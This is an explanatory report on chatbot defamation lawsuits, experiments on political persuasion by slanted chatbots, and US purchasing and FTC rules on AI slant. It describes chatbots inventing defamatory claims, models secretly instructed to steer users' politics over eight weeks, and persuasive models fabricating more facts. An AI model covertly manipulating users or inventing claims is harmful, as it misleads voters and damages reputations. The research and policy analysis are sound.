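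Starbuck also relies on statements that Google's chatbot generated about itself. It said that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives disliked, and that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google says that he misused its tools to make them hallucinate. Adams let both claims stand for now, because at this stage the court asks only whether they are possible. The chatbot's statements are very weak evidence, because a chatbot that can invent a criminal record can also invent a confession or a count of users. Adams did not find that Google built in a political bias.

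The last obstacle for plaintiffs is showing harm. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Walters admitted he had suffered none, and that he could not win punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. Starbuck says he fears an attack on his family, which is enough for his claim to proceed.

Wolf River Electric looks stronger on this point than either of them. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general. The state had never sued it. If customers did cancel for that reason, readers believed the claim and the company lost money. A court that treated Wolf River as a private figure would probably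 require it to prove only negligence. But the case stalled over which court should hear it. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes Wolf River's July 2025 request to return to state court as still pending.

### German courts and data protection

German courts have been quicker to hold companies responsible. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely stated that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

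The Munich case concerned the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. When people searched for either name with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the AI Overview described the company as a scam and listed the features of the supposed fraud. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* explains that the overview had confused the publishers with other companies. The publishers sent Google a formal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still produced much the same answer.

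The court treated the Overview as Google's own statement because the Overview combined several sources into an answer that none of them contained. Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports that the judges rejected this argument because nothing in the text warned readers that it might be unreliable. Google must stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*.

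Most of the American plaintiffs want a different remedy. An injunction under German law stops a false statement from being repeated, so the publishers did not have to prove negligence, malice or lost sales. It gives a victim less money but may well correct the record sooner. The Munich publishers got their ruling about four months after their January searches, while Keene was still pleading his case more than a year after his first complaint.

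Chatbot fabrications have also led to complaints under European data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed one against OpenAI in April 2024 over a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong and OpenAI said it could not correct. In March 2025 noyb filed another with Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of two of his sons, while including true details such as his home town.

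A complaint of this kind does not depend on whether anyone believed the answer or whether the company meant harm. The remedy is difficult because a model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer could edit. The company can filter the answer or give the model a search tool, but the model may still tend to produce the false claim, and a regulator would have to decide whether such measures count as a correction.

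### What liability leaves out

Defamation law works best for someone who knows what the chatbot said, can prove a loss and can afford a long case. Many victims will never know what was said about them, because chatbot conversations are private and the answers vary. Wolf River learned of its problem only because customers mentioned it. Even people who do find out have won little money in the United States. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reported that, as of autumn 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, and none of the American cases above has produced an award since.

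Results also seem to depend on who complains. A senator got a model withdrawn from a website within days, while Keene, who holds no such office, alleges that errors continued for well over a year. The Munich court record and the complaints by Keene and Starbuck all describe a company that repeated false claims after being told about them. This supports a fairly narrow duty on chatbot services to accept complaints, check them, and correct or block false claims by a deadline. Such a duty would help people who cannot prove actual malice, but it would need safeguards, because politicians could use it to suppress true reports and a cautious company might block everything about anyone who complained.

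Many harmful fabrications, such as a wrong polling date, damage nobody's reputation, so there is no plaintiff. Slant rarely gives anyone grounds to sue either, but a lawsuit over fabrication can still affect a chatbot's politics. When Meta settled with Starbuck over the invented claim about the Capitol riot, it also hired him to advise on "ideological and political bias" in its AI, although no court had found the AI biased.

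## Experiments on people: do slanted or false answers change minds?

Tests, audits and court files show what chatbots write, but not whether it changes anyone's mind. The best evidence on that comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to a slanted chatbot or to a comparison, such as a neutral one. With enough people, the groups should be otherwise alike, so a later difference in their opinions comes from the chatbot.

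Some researchers report effects in points on a 0-to-100 scale, and others in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's opinions vary. If support for Westmark's rent cap averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points.

### Chatbots with a hidden lean

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, and the third was neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision.

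Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. People's opinions also shifted towards the chatbot's slant on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage.

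The neutral version also moved members of both parties to the left on two topics that liberals tend to favour, and the liberal version moved them no further. Simply learning about a policy may make it more appealing, so a change of opinion does not prove that an answer was slanted.

These effects are large, but participants were also heavily exposed to slanted answers. The researchers wrote the slant into the instructions for each topic, required at least three messages, and measured opinions immediately afterwards. An ordinary chatbot's slant is usually milder and unplanned.

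Researchers at Yale and Rutgers tested that milder kind. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, written with its default framing or with a deliberately liberal or conservative one. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

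| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. This is the most direct evidence that slant can influence people even when nobody intends it and no statement is false. But the evidence is fragile, because the researchers found no effect of the default summaries in any group when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Both events were also protests associated with the left, and Wikipedia is a convenient baseline but not a neutral one.

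Slant can also reach people through writing tools. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty, some with suggestions from a biased autocomplete tool.

### Chatbots told to persuade

The largest experiments tested deliberate persuasion. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had people chat with a model that openly promoted a candidate. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of political advertisements tested in earlier elections. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians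 and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that chatbots also shifted opinion on a Massachusetts ballot question about psychedelic drugs by 10 points or more. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump and Harris long before the experiment, and fewer had done so about psychedelics. A chatbot may therefore have more influence over a town's vote on rents than over a presidential election.

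In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested which features make a chatbot persuasive by having 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. On average, a persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, a widespread worry about propaganda, added less than one point. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 under a basic instruction.

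Those facts were often wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. About 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all their conditions.

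The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a model pushed to give more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts making them up. A company that trains a chatbot to persuade may therefore make it fabricate more without meaning to.

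Lin and colleagues also found that, in all three countries, models promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models promoting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to facts. An AI model checked the claims, but professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of the public supported its verdicts. One of the researchers compared the result with findings that right-wing social media users share more inaccurate information. Vargiu and Nai point instead to gaps in the models' knowledge. Whatever the explanation, chatbots can fabricate more for one side than the other when people ask them to argue a case, though this may not be true when people ask plain questions.

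Studies disagree on whether conversation makes chatbots more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally targeted messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive.

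### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to raise a political subject. They built a chatbot with standard features such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some had a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

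Other participants used an unmodified chatbot throughout. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
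| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The one-point shift could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The result on all three questions together is just strong enough to suggest a real but tiny effect.

One reason for the weak result is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. This explains only part of the gap, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people who received a covert argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is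 probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

The effect also did not build up as participants received more covert arguments. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for such arguments received more than twice as many as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

Velez and colleagues argue that users' reactions would also discourage a company from trying this, but their evidence that a careful company would lose business is weak. People with the covert version rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but these differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Participants also did not use the chatbot noticeably less during the experiment, though the researchers were paying them to use it.

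The experiment tested covert steering on one issue. Ordinary slant doesn't require steering, because it appears when a resident asks about rent control. A smaller experiment during the first four weeks comes closer to testing ordinary slant. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This suggests that a slanted answer has more influence when the user is already discussing the subject, although the researchers chose the subject here.

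A deliberate campaign, by contrast, can use a chatbot to argue at length and may change many minds, but it first has to get people to talk to the chatbot.

### How often people ask about politics

Political conversations are a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Claude's users may not be typical, and chatbots have so many users that even a small share is many people.

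*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data from April and May 2026, found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation. In states that held primary elections in May, the political share of conversations rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later, so people do turn to chatbots when they have a decision to make.

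Some voters do ask chatbots for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the final round of the mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another Democrat. The advice followed from her stated aim, so it is not evidence of slant, but it shows that an answer can bear directly on a vote.

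It is disputed whether people who raise politics with a chatbot are easy to influence. Velez and colleagues expect them to be the most politically engaged people, whose views are hardest to change. But people also ask chatbots about things they haven't made up their minds about. One reader of the Claude analysis described using chatbots for county council races that almost nobody covers. Voters in these races have few other sources to correct a slanted or invented answer.

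News use is also limited but probably growing. In August 2025, 9% of American adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and 75% said they never did, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. In February 2026, 13% of 5,119 adults said they used chatbots for news (Pew Research Center (2026)). The two surveys worded the question differently, so the difference is not an exact measure of growth. The October 2026 figure for election information, mentioned earlier, is similar at 8%.

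People's expectations of the answers are less clear. In the experiment on covertly biased chatbots, about 81% of participants' opening questions on the obscure topics asked what the topic was, and about 6% of participants sought the model's opinion. But when they had a budget to divide, 48% asked what the chatbot thought. People thus seem to use the same chatbot both to look things up and to get advice. This is consistent with the FTC's view that consumers expect answers free of hidden steering, but doesn't prove it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans distrust companies to manage AI responsibly, and 67% distrust the government to regulate it.

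### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Chatbots can change people's factual beliefs as well as their opinions. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. After three rounds of messages, 34% of those who received no warning had abandoned the view completely.

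ChatGPT was giving the economists' view here, but there is little reason to think that people would have resisted if it had confidently made something up. In the British experiments, the most persuasive conditions were also among the least accurate, so participants evidently did not catch enough errors to avoid being persuaded. These experiments measured opinions rather than fact-checking, and a user at home might look more things up. The court cases give mixed evidence on whether people catch inventions. The journalist in the Walters case discovered ChatGPT's within 90 minutes, but Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts because of Google's.

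Noticing a slant may not be enough to resist it. In the experiment with the mayor's budget, 54% of the people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but Fisher and colleagues detected no difference in how far it swayed those who recognised it and those who didn't. The comparison included fewer than 200 people, so it could have missed a modest protective effect.

People also seem to notice slant less when it favours their own side. Democrats saw a smaller leftward slant than Republicans did in the ratings described earlier, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that Republicans were more likely to regard ChatGPT as biased against their party. But a slant that people already agree with may also change their views less. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that chatbots could reduce people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but could not increase it. Lin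 and colleagues found a slight strengthening, so the evidence is mixed.

Advance warnings work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were warned that chatbots make unintentional mistakes, can be instructed to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in opinions by about half. Telling people which side the chatbot would take did not help noticeably more. The warning had no significant effect on general trust in AI.

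But a warning can also make true answers less persuasive. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, its corrections became 28% less persuasive, and the share who completely abandoned their mistaken view fell from 34% to 22%. Participants also argued back more. Politicians who call chatbots biased could therefore make their supporters harder to correct as well as harder to mislead.

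A label saying only that AI wrote a text does much less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels made no difference to how persuasive policy messages were, although most participants believed the labels. Disclosure rules can easily require these labels, but the labels give people no reason to doubt the text.

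Phan and colleagues claim that people take chatbots as neutral and so do not discount what they read. Belief in a chatbot's neutrality does appear to help it persuade, since attacking that belief weakened ChatGPT's influence. But much of the influence seems to come from the arguments themselves. The labels made no difference, and Waldron cites a study in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert.

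None of these warnings marked a particular claim as doubtful. A chatbot that wrote "I am not sure of this date" would give users something specific to check, and might not make them doubt the rest of the answer. Researchers would need to test this kind of warning separately, on both true and false answers.

### From a changed opinion to a legal harm

In two studies, most of the shift faded within weeks, but some remained. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. A conversation in September should therefore influence a November vote less than one just before the election. The studies of covertly biased chatbots and history summaries measured only immediate effects.

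The settings also differ from real campaigns. Participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the results may not carry over to real political environments. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a chatbot, and they also hear from the other side. The eight-week study was more realistic, but its participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

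Small effects can decide a close vote if they reach enough people. Suppose that 4,000 opponents of Westmark's rent cap use a chatbot that covertly argues for it. A shift of one percentage point would produce 40 extra votes for the cap. That figure is very uncertain, because the study's margin of error runs from a loss of 64 votes to a gain of 148. An openly persuasive chatbot would produce 42 extra votes if just 200 opponents agreed to talk to it and support among them rose by 21 points.

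Even a decisive shift in opinion is not necessarily harmful. People change their minds for good reasons, and the participants who gave up mistaken beliefs about economics may be better off. A law that treated every change of opinion as an injury would also apply to canvassing, newspapers and much teaching. To justify regulation, legislators need to identify some further wrong, such as false claims, a hidden instruction, or one company's influence over millions of people who do not know about it.

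For covert steering, the hidden instruction itself could be the wrong that justifies regulation. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors who regularly send it the same prompts could detect a change. For open persuasion, the high rate of false claims is a stronger ground for action than the persuasion itself. Ordinary, unintended slant is the hardest to justify regulating. The only experiment in this section that tested a product's default framing found an average shift of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and it did not follow up with readers afterwards.

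## American rules against slanted AI and the free-speech objection

In response to politically slanted AI, the US government has set conditions on the models it buys and proposed treating hidden steering as consumer deception. The First Amendment leaves officials fairly free to decide what the government buys, but sharply limits what they can demand of companies that sell to everyone else.

### Conditions on what the government buys

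The White House issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI, and says DEI includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. All its examples concern left-wing slant, including historically impossible pictures from Google's image generator and a model that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

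The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

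The first principle covers fabrication as well as slant, since a model that admits uncertainty should invent less. The second mainly covers deliberate steering. A political lean that came from raters' preferences would probably not break the rule for developers, because nobody intended it. Deliberate slant is also acceptable if the vendor discloses it, for example by sharing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results. If the Westmark landlord offered its chatbot to a federal housing agency, it could probably satisfy the neutrality principle by revealing the line about rent control.

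If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

On 11 December 2025, three weeks late, the White House budget office gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies to request four things from anyone offering them a language model: its acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that breach the principles. The memorandum, M-26-04, repeats the neutrality principle but drops the order's reference to DEI, so as written it applies equally to right-wing slant.

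An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, may also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output the filters block, and the results of the vendor's bias tests. Vought suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics, much as Anthropic does with Claude. Agencies may also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any other government, which would include an American state.

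Agencies had to put these terms into new contracts at once and update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026. They should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. The memo does not apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

### What the purchasing rules leave out

The memo sets no standard test or pass mark. A vendor may choose its own bias test, run it and grade the answers, and an agency need not ask for the results unless it thinks it needs them. The choice of test matters a great deal because a model's measured slant can change sharply with the instructions it is given, as the rerun of the Washington Post's test showed.

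The rules are just as loose on fabrication. Model cards often include benchmark scores, but the memo does not require vendors to report a fabrication rate, so a vendor could meet the minimum requirements with a model that usually guesses when it cannot answer a question.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security think tank, sees another gap. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), FDD complains that agencies cannot inspect the training data or the systems that fetch web pages, so they cannot tell whether an answer relies on a hostile government's media. The memo lets agencies ask about training done abroad, but an American company's model trained entirely in California could still have learned from Russian state news sites.

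Many agencies also buy AI through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained the model. Vought tells agencies to take this into account, which in practice may mean accepting less information.

Some of this looseness is reasonable. The order told the budget office to allow for technical limitations and avoid being too prescriptive, and no available test of slant is reliable enough to justify cancelling a contract over a difference of a few points. But the result is closer to a paperwork requirement than to a check on what models write.

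There is little public evidence of how agencies have used these powers. The best-known federal decisions about AI companies came about in other ways, so they don't show whether the disclosure process works. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) point out that the Department of Defense awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok praised Hitler. The award came in July 2025, just before the order. In February 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company", but his stated grievance was that Anthropic had tried to hold the military to the company's terms of service.

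### Slant as consumer deception

State officials had already tried treating slant as deception. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the companies might be misleading consumers and demanded records of how they built their chatbots. It was a weak test case because a ranking of presidents is largely an opinion, which no record could prove false, and a single question cannot establish a slant. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

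The federal version is more careful. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, the same day as the purchasing memo. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how deception law applies to state laws that require changes to "truthful" AI outputs. The FTC (2026) announced its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote.

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the test the agency has used since 1984, a company's conduct is deceptive if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and the point is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decisions (PPC Land, 2026). Free Press (2026), an American media advocacy group, notes that the FTC does not have to prove that anyone was actually deceived.

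The proposed statement's argument starts with what AI companies promise. Some promises are explicit, such as xAI's advertising of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC also finds an implied promise. According to Inside Privacy, the agency reasons that a company selling a tool for solving problems and providing information is telling customers that the tool will try to do those things well.

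The FTC then argues that consumers believe these promises. It cites a figure that people accept AI answers without fact-checking them more than 90% of the time. PPC Land traces the figure to a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. The figure suggests that people rely on AI answers, but it does not show what they assume about a chatbot's politics.

The FTC concludes from this that a company probably deceives its customers if it steers answers towards goals they did not choose and would not expect. The proposed statement gives the example of a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. A company could be liable whether it was promoting its own politics or responding to public pressure. It could also be liable if it was trying to obey a state law, according to the passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement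 Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

On this theory, the deception would be material because customers may pay for a product that does not work as advertised or rely on answers that are worse by design. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC does not treat every departure from accuracy as steering. The agency accepts that developers balance accuracy against other goals, such as brevity and clarity, and that users may ask for something untrue, such as a short story.

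The Westmark landlord's chatbot would be a clear violation if the company advertised it as an accurate guide to housing and did not disclose the instruction. For ordinary slant, such as a chatbot leaning towards tenants because its raters did, the FTC would have to show that the developer intended it. Most of the slant that researchers have measured in controlled tests is of this ordinary kind, or at least nobody has proved otherwise. Unlike outside testers, the FTC can demand internal documents.

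### Why fabrication alone does not count

The proposal excludes hallucinations that result from the limits of the technology. If the Westmark chatbot invents a council vote, the company has not deceived anyone in the FTC's sense, because the company was trying to provide a correct answer. But the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) points out that a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often its product hallucinates. If a company advertised that 1% of answers contained invented facts when its own tests had found 10%, the FTC could act on the advertisement.

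This is a sensible limit for deception law, but it leaves out most of the harm that audits have found. A voter who receives a wrong registration deadline has no protection under the proposal if the company was honest about its error rate or never mentioned one.

### The disclosure that would cure it

A company can avoid liability by telling users that its system puts other goals ahead of what they ask for. The FTC would not accept a line in the terms of service or a notice that appears only once. The further a chatbot departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. Gab would probably face little risk of liability for Arya, which it openly advertises as a conservative chatbot.

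The proposed statement gives much less help to a company that does not think of itself as ideological. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and handle others carefully. PPC Land notes that the FTC does not define where such safety training ends and ideological steering begins, and the agency concedes in a footnote that the line "may be difficult to draw".

Such a notice would have to be fairly specific to work, since detailed warnings reduced chatbots' influence in the experiments described earlier but a bare AI label did not. A permanent notice on every answer might protect users from a slanted summary of the rent debate, but it could also do harm by making them doubt the correct polling date.

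### Whether the proposal has taken effect

The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after the deadline for comments. Even a final version would create no new duties. BCLP (2026), another law firm, says a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. To punish a company, the FTC would still have to bring a case and persuade a court that its reading of Section 5 is right.

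The FTC has not yet tested its theory in this way. The AI cases cited in the proposed statement all concern false marketing claims, such as claims about how well a product worked or how much money it would earn its buyers. None depends on the political slant of an answer.

A policy that nobody has enforced can still affect companies, because an investigation is expensive even for a business that would win in court. A cautious developer might change its model to avoid attention. Critics call this kind of pressure jawboning, which Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute defined in 2022 as the use of official speech to inappropriately compel private action. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF expect uneven enforcement, and note that the FTC has taken no action against xAI over Grok, although the changes to Grok's instructions are among the clearest known examples of steering.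 The FTC's first case would be a good test of its even-handedness, depending on whether it involved a company that the administration likes.

### The claim against Colorado's law

The December order was mainly about state AI laws, and the FTC's proposal singles out Colorado's. The state passed the original version in 2024 to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. xAI sued over the law in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice joined the case, arguing that the law compelled discrimination. On 27 April a federal court barred Colorado from enforcing it until the state had written detailed rules and the court had ruled on the constitutional challenge. The legislature then replaced the law with a revised version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

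The FTC argues that the new version has many of the same problems. Suppose a company sells software that predicts which applicants for a flat will fall behind with the rent, and the software gives one ethnic group lower scores on average. To avoid a discrimination claim, the company might adjust the scores to close the gap. If the original scores were more accurate and the company kept advertising the software as accurate, the FTC would say the company had deceived the landlords who bought it. The agency extends this reasoning to chatbots. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports its view that companies may break the law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses.

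The FTC also argues that federal law overrides Colorado's where the two conflict. This is the weakest part of the proposal. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out, the revised law covers tools that influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters, and excludes systems not intended for that use. It requires developers to document their systems and businesses to notify the people affected. It does not require companies to lie about accuracy, and it has very little to do with how a chatbot discusses politics.

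The FTC's own remedy also undermines the claim that the state and federal laws conflict. A court can find a conflict if a company cannot obey both laws at once, or if the state law gets in the way of what Congress intended. But if a prominent notice cures the deception, a company could comply with both laws by following Colorado's and disclosing that it had done so. Steptoe identifies this as a possible route for companies.

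A federal appeals court has also set a precedent against enforcing policy statements as though they were law. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission published a policy statement on open access to the internet, and in 2008 it used those principles against the cable company Comcast for interfering with file-sharing. The court threw out the decision in 2010 because the commission had not tied it to any duty Congress had given the agency.

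The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, makes the opposite argument about consumers' expectations. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey state law and not to discriminate, so a company that ignored Colorado's rules would be more likely to deceive them than one that followed them. It cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll measured support for a rule rather than beliefs about how products already work, but the FTC offers no survey to support its own view.

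### Whether anyone is being deceived

The best argument for the proposal is that users cannot detect steering themselves. A Westmark resident who reads a lopsided answer about rents cannot see the instruction behind it, whereas a customer who buys a faulty kettle soon finds out. A public agency that can demand documents can uncover such instructions. It does not have to decide what a neutral answer would look like, as long as it can show that the company secretly aimed for something other than neutrality.

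FDD supports the proposal and wants to extend it. It asks the FTC to treat undisclosed reliance on hostile governments' media as a possible deception, and to require chatbots to label answers that draw heavily on such sources. It compares this with existing rules that make influencers reveal when companies pay them. FDD also wants developers that advertise accuracy to keep records of their main data sources so they can back up the claim.

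The record-keeping idea fits deception law well because it applies to claims companies have chosen to make. The labelling rule is harder to justify. Unlike influencers, who know who paid them, developers may not know which of billions of training documents shaped an answer. Labels would be more practical for web pages a chatbot has just retrieved and cited.

Critics reply that the FTC has not shown that consumers hold the belief its case rests on. The law firm Reed Smith quotes the FTC's assertion that consumers "have no basis to believe" that AI systems pursue hidden ideological aims. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF found no survey, study or complaint data to support this, although the FTC expects companies to substantiate claims about their own products. They add that promising unfiltered truth is different from promising safety, and that customers choose between products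 partly on that basis.

The lack of a survey would not necessarily defeat a case against a particular company. If a developer advertised that it gave its chatbot no political instructions, but the system prompt contained some, a court would hardly need polling to find the claim misleading. A survey matters much more for the FTC's general claim that every AI company has implicitly promised the best possible answer, for which there is little evidence. Half of American adults use chatbots, and many of them have heard politicians call the products biased, so some presumably expect a slant.

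A related objection is that no model has an unaltered version from which its developer has departed. This is a serious problem for any rule that requires a "best output", but less of a problem where the FTC can identify a specific hidden instruction, because the agency could compare the chatbot's answers with and without that instruction.

The critics also doubt that Congress gave the FTC this power. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance, and Section 5 does not mention AI or the accuracy of speech. The proposal also carries a political risk. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares it with the agency's 1978 plan to limit television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes. The Washington Post accused the FTC of becoming a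 "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers.

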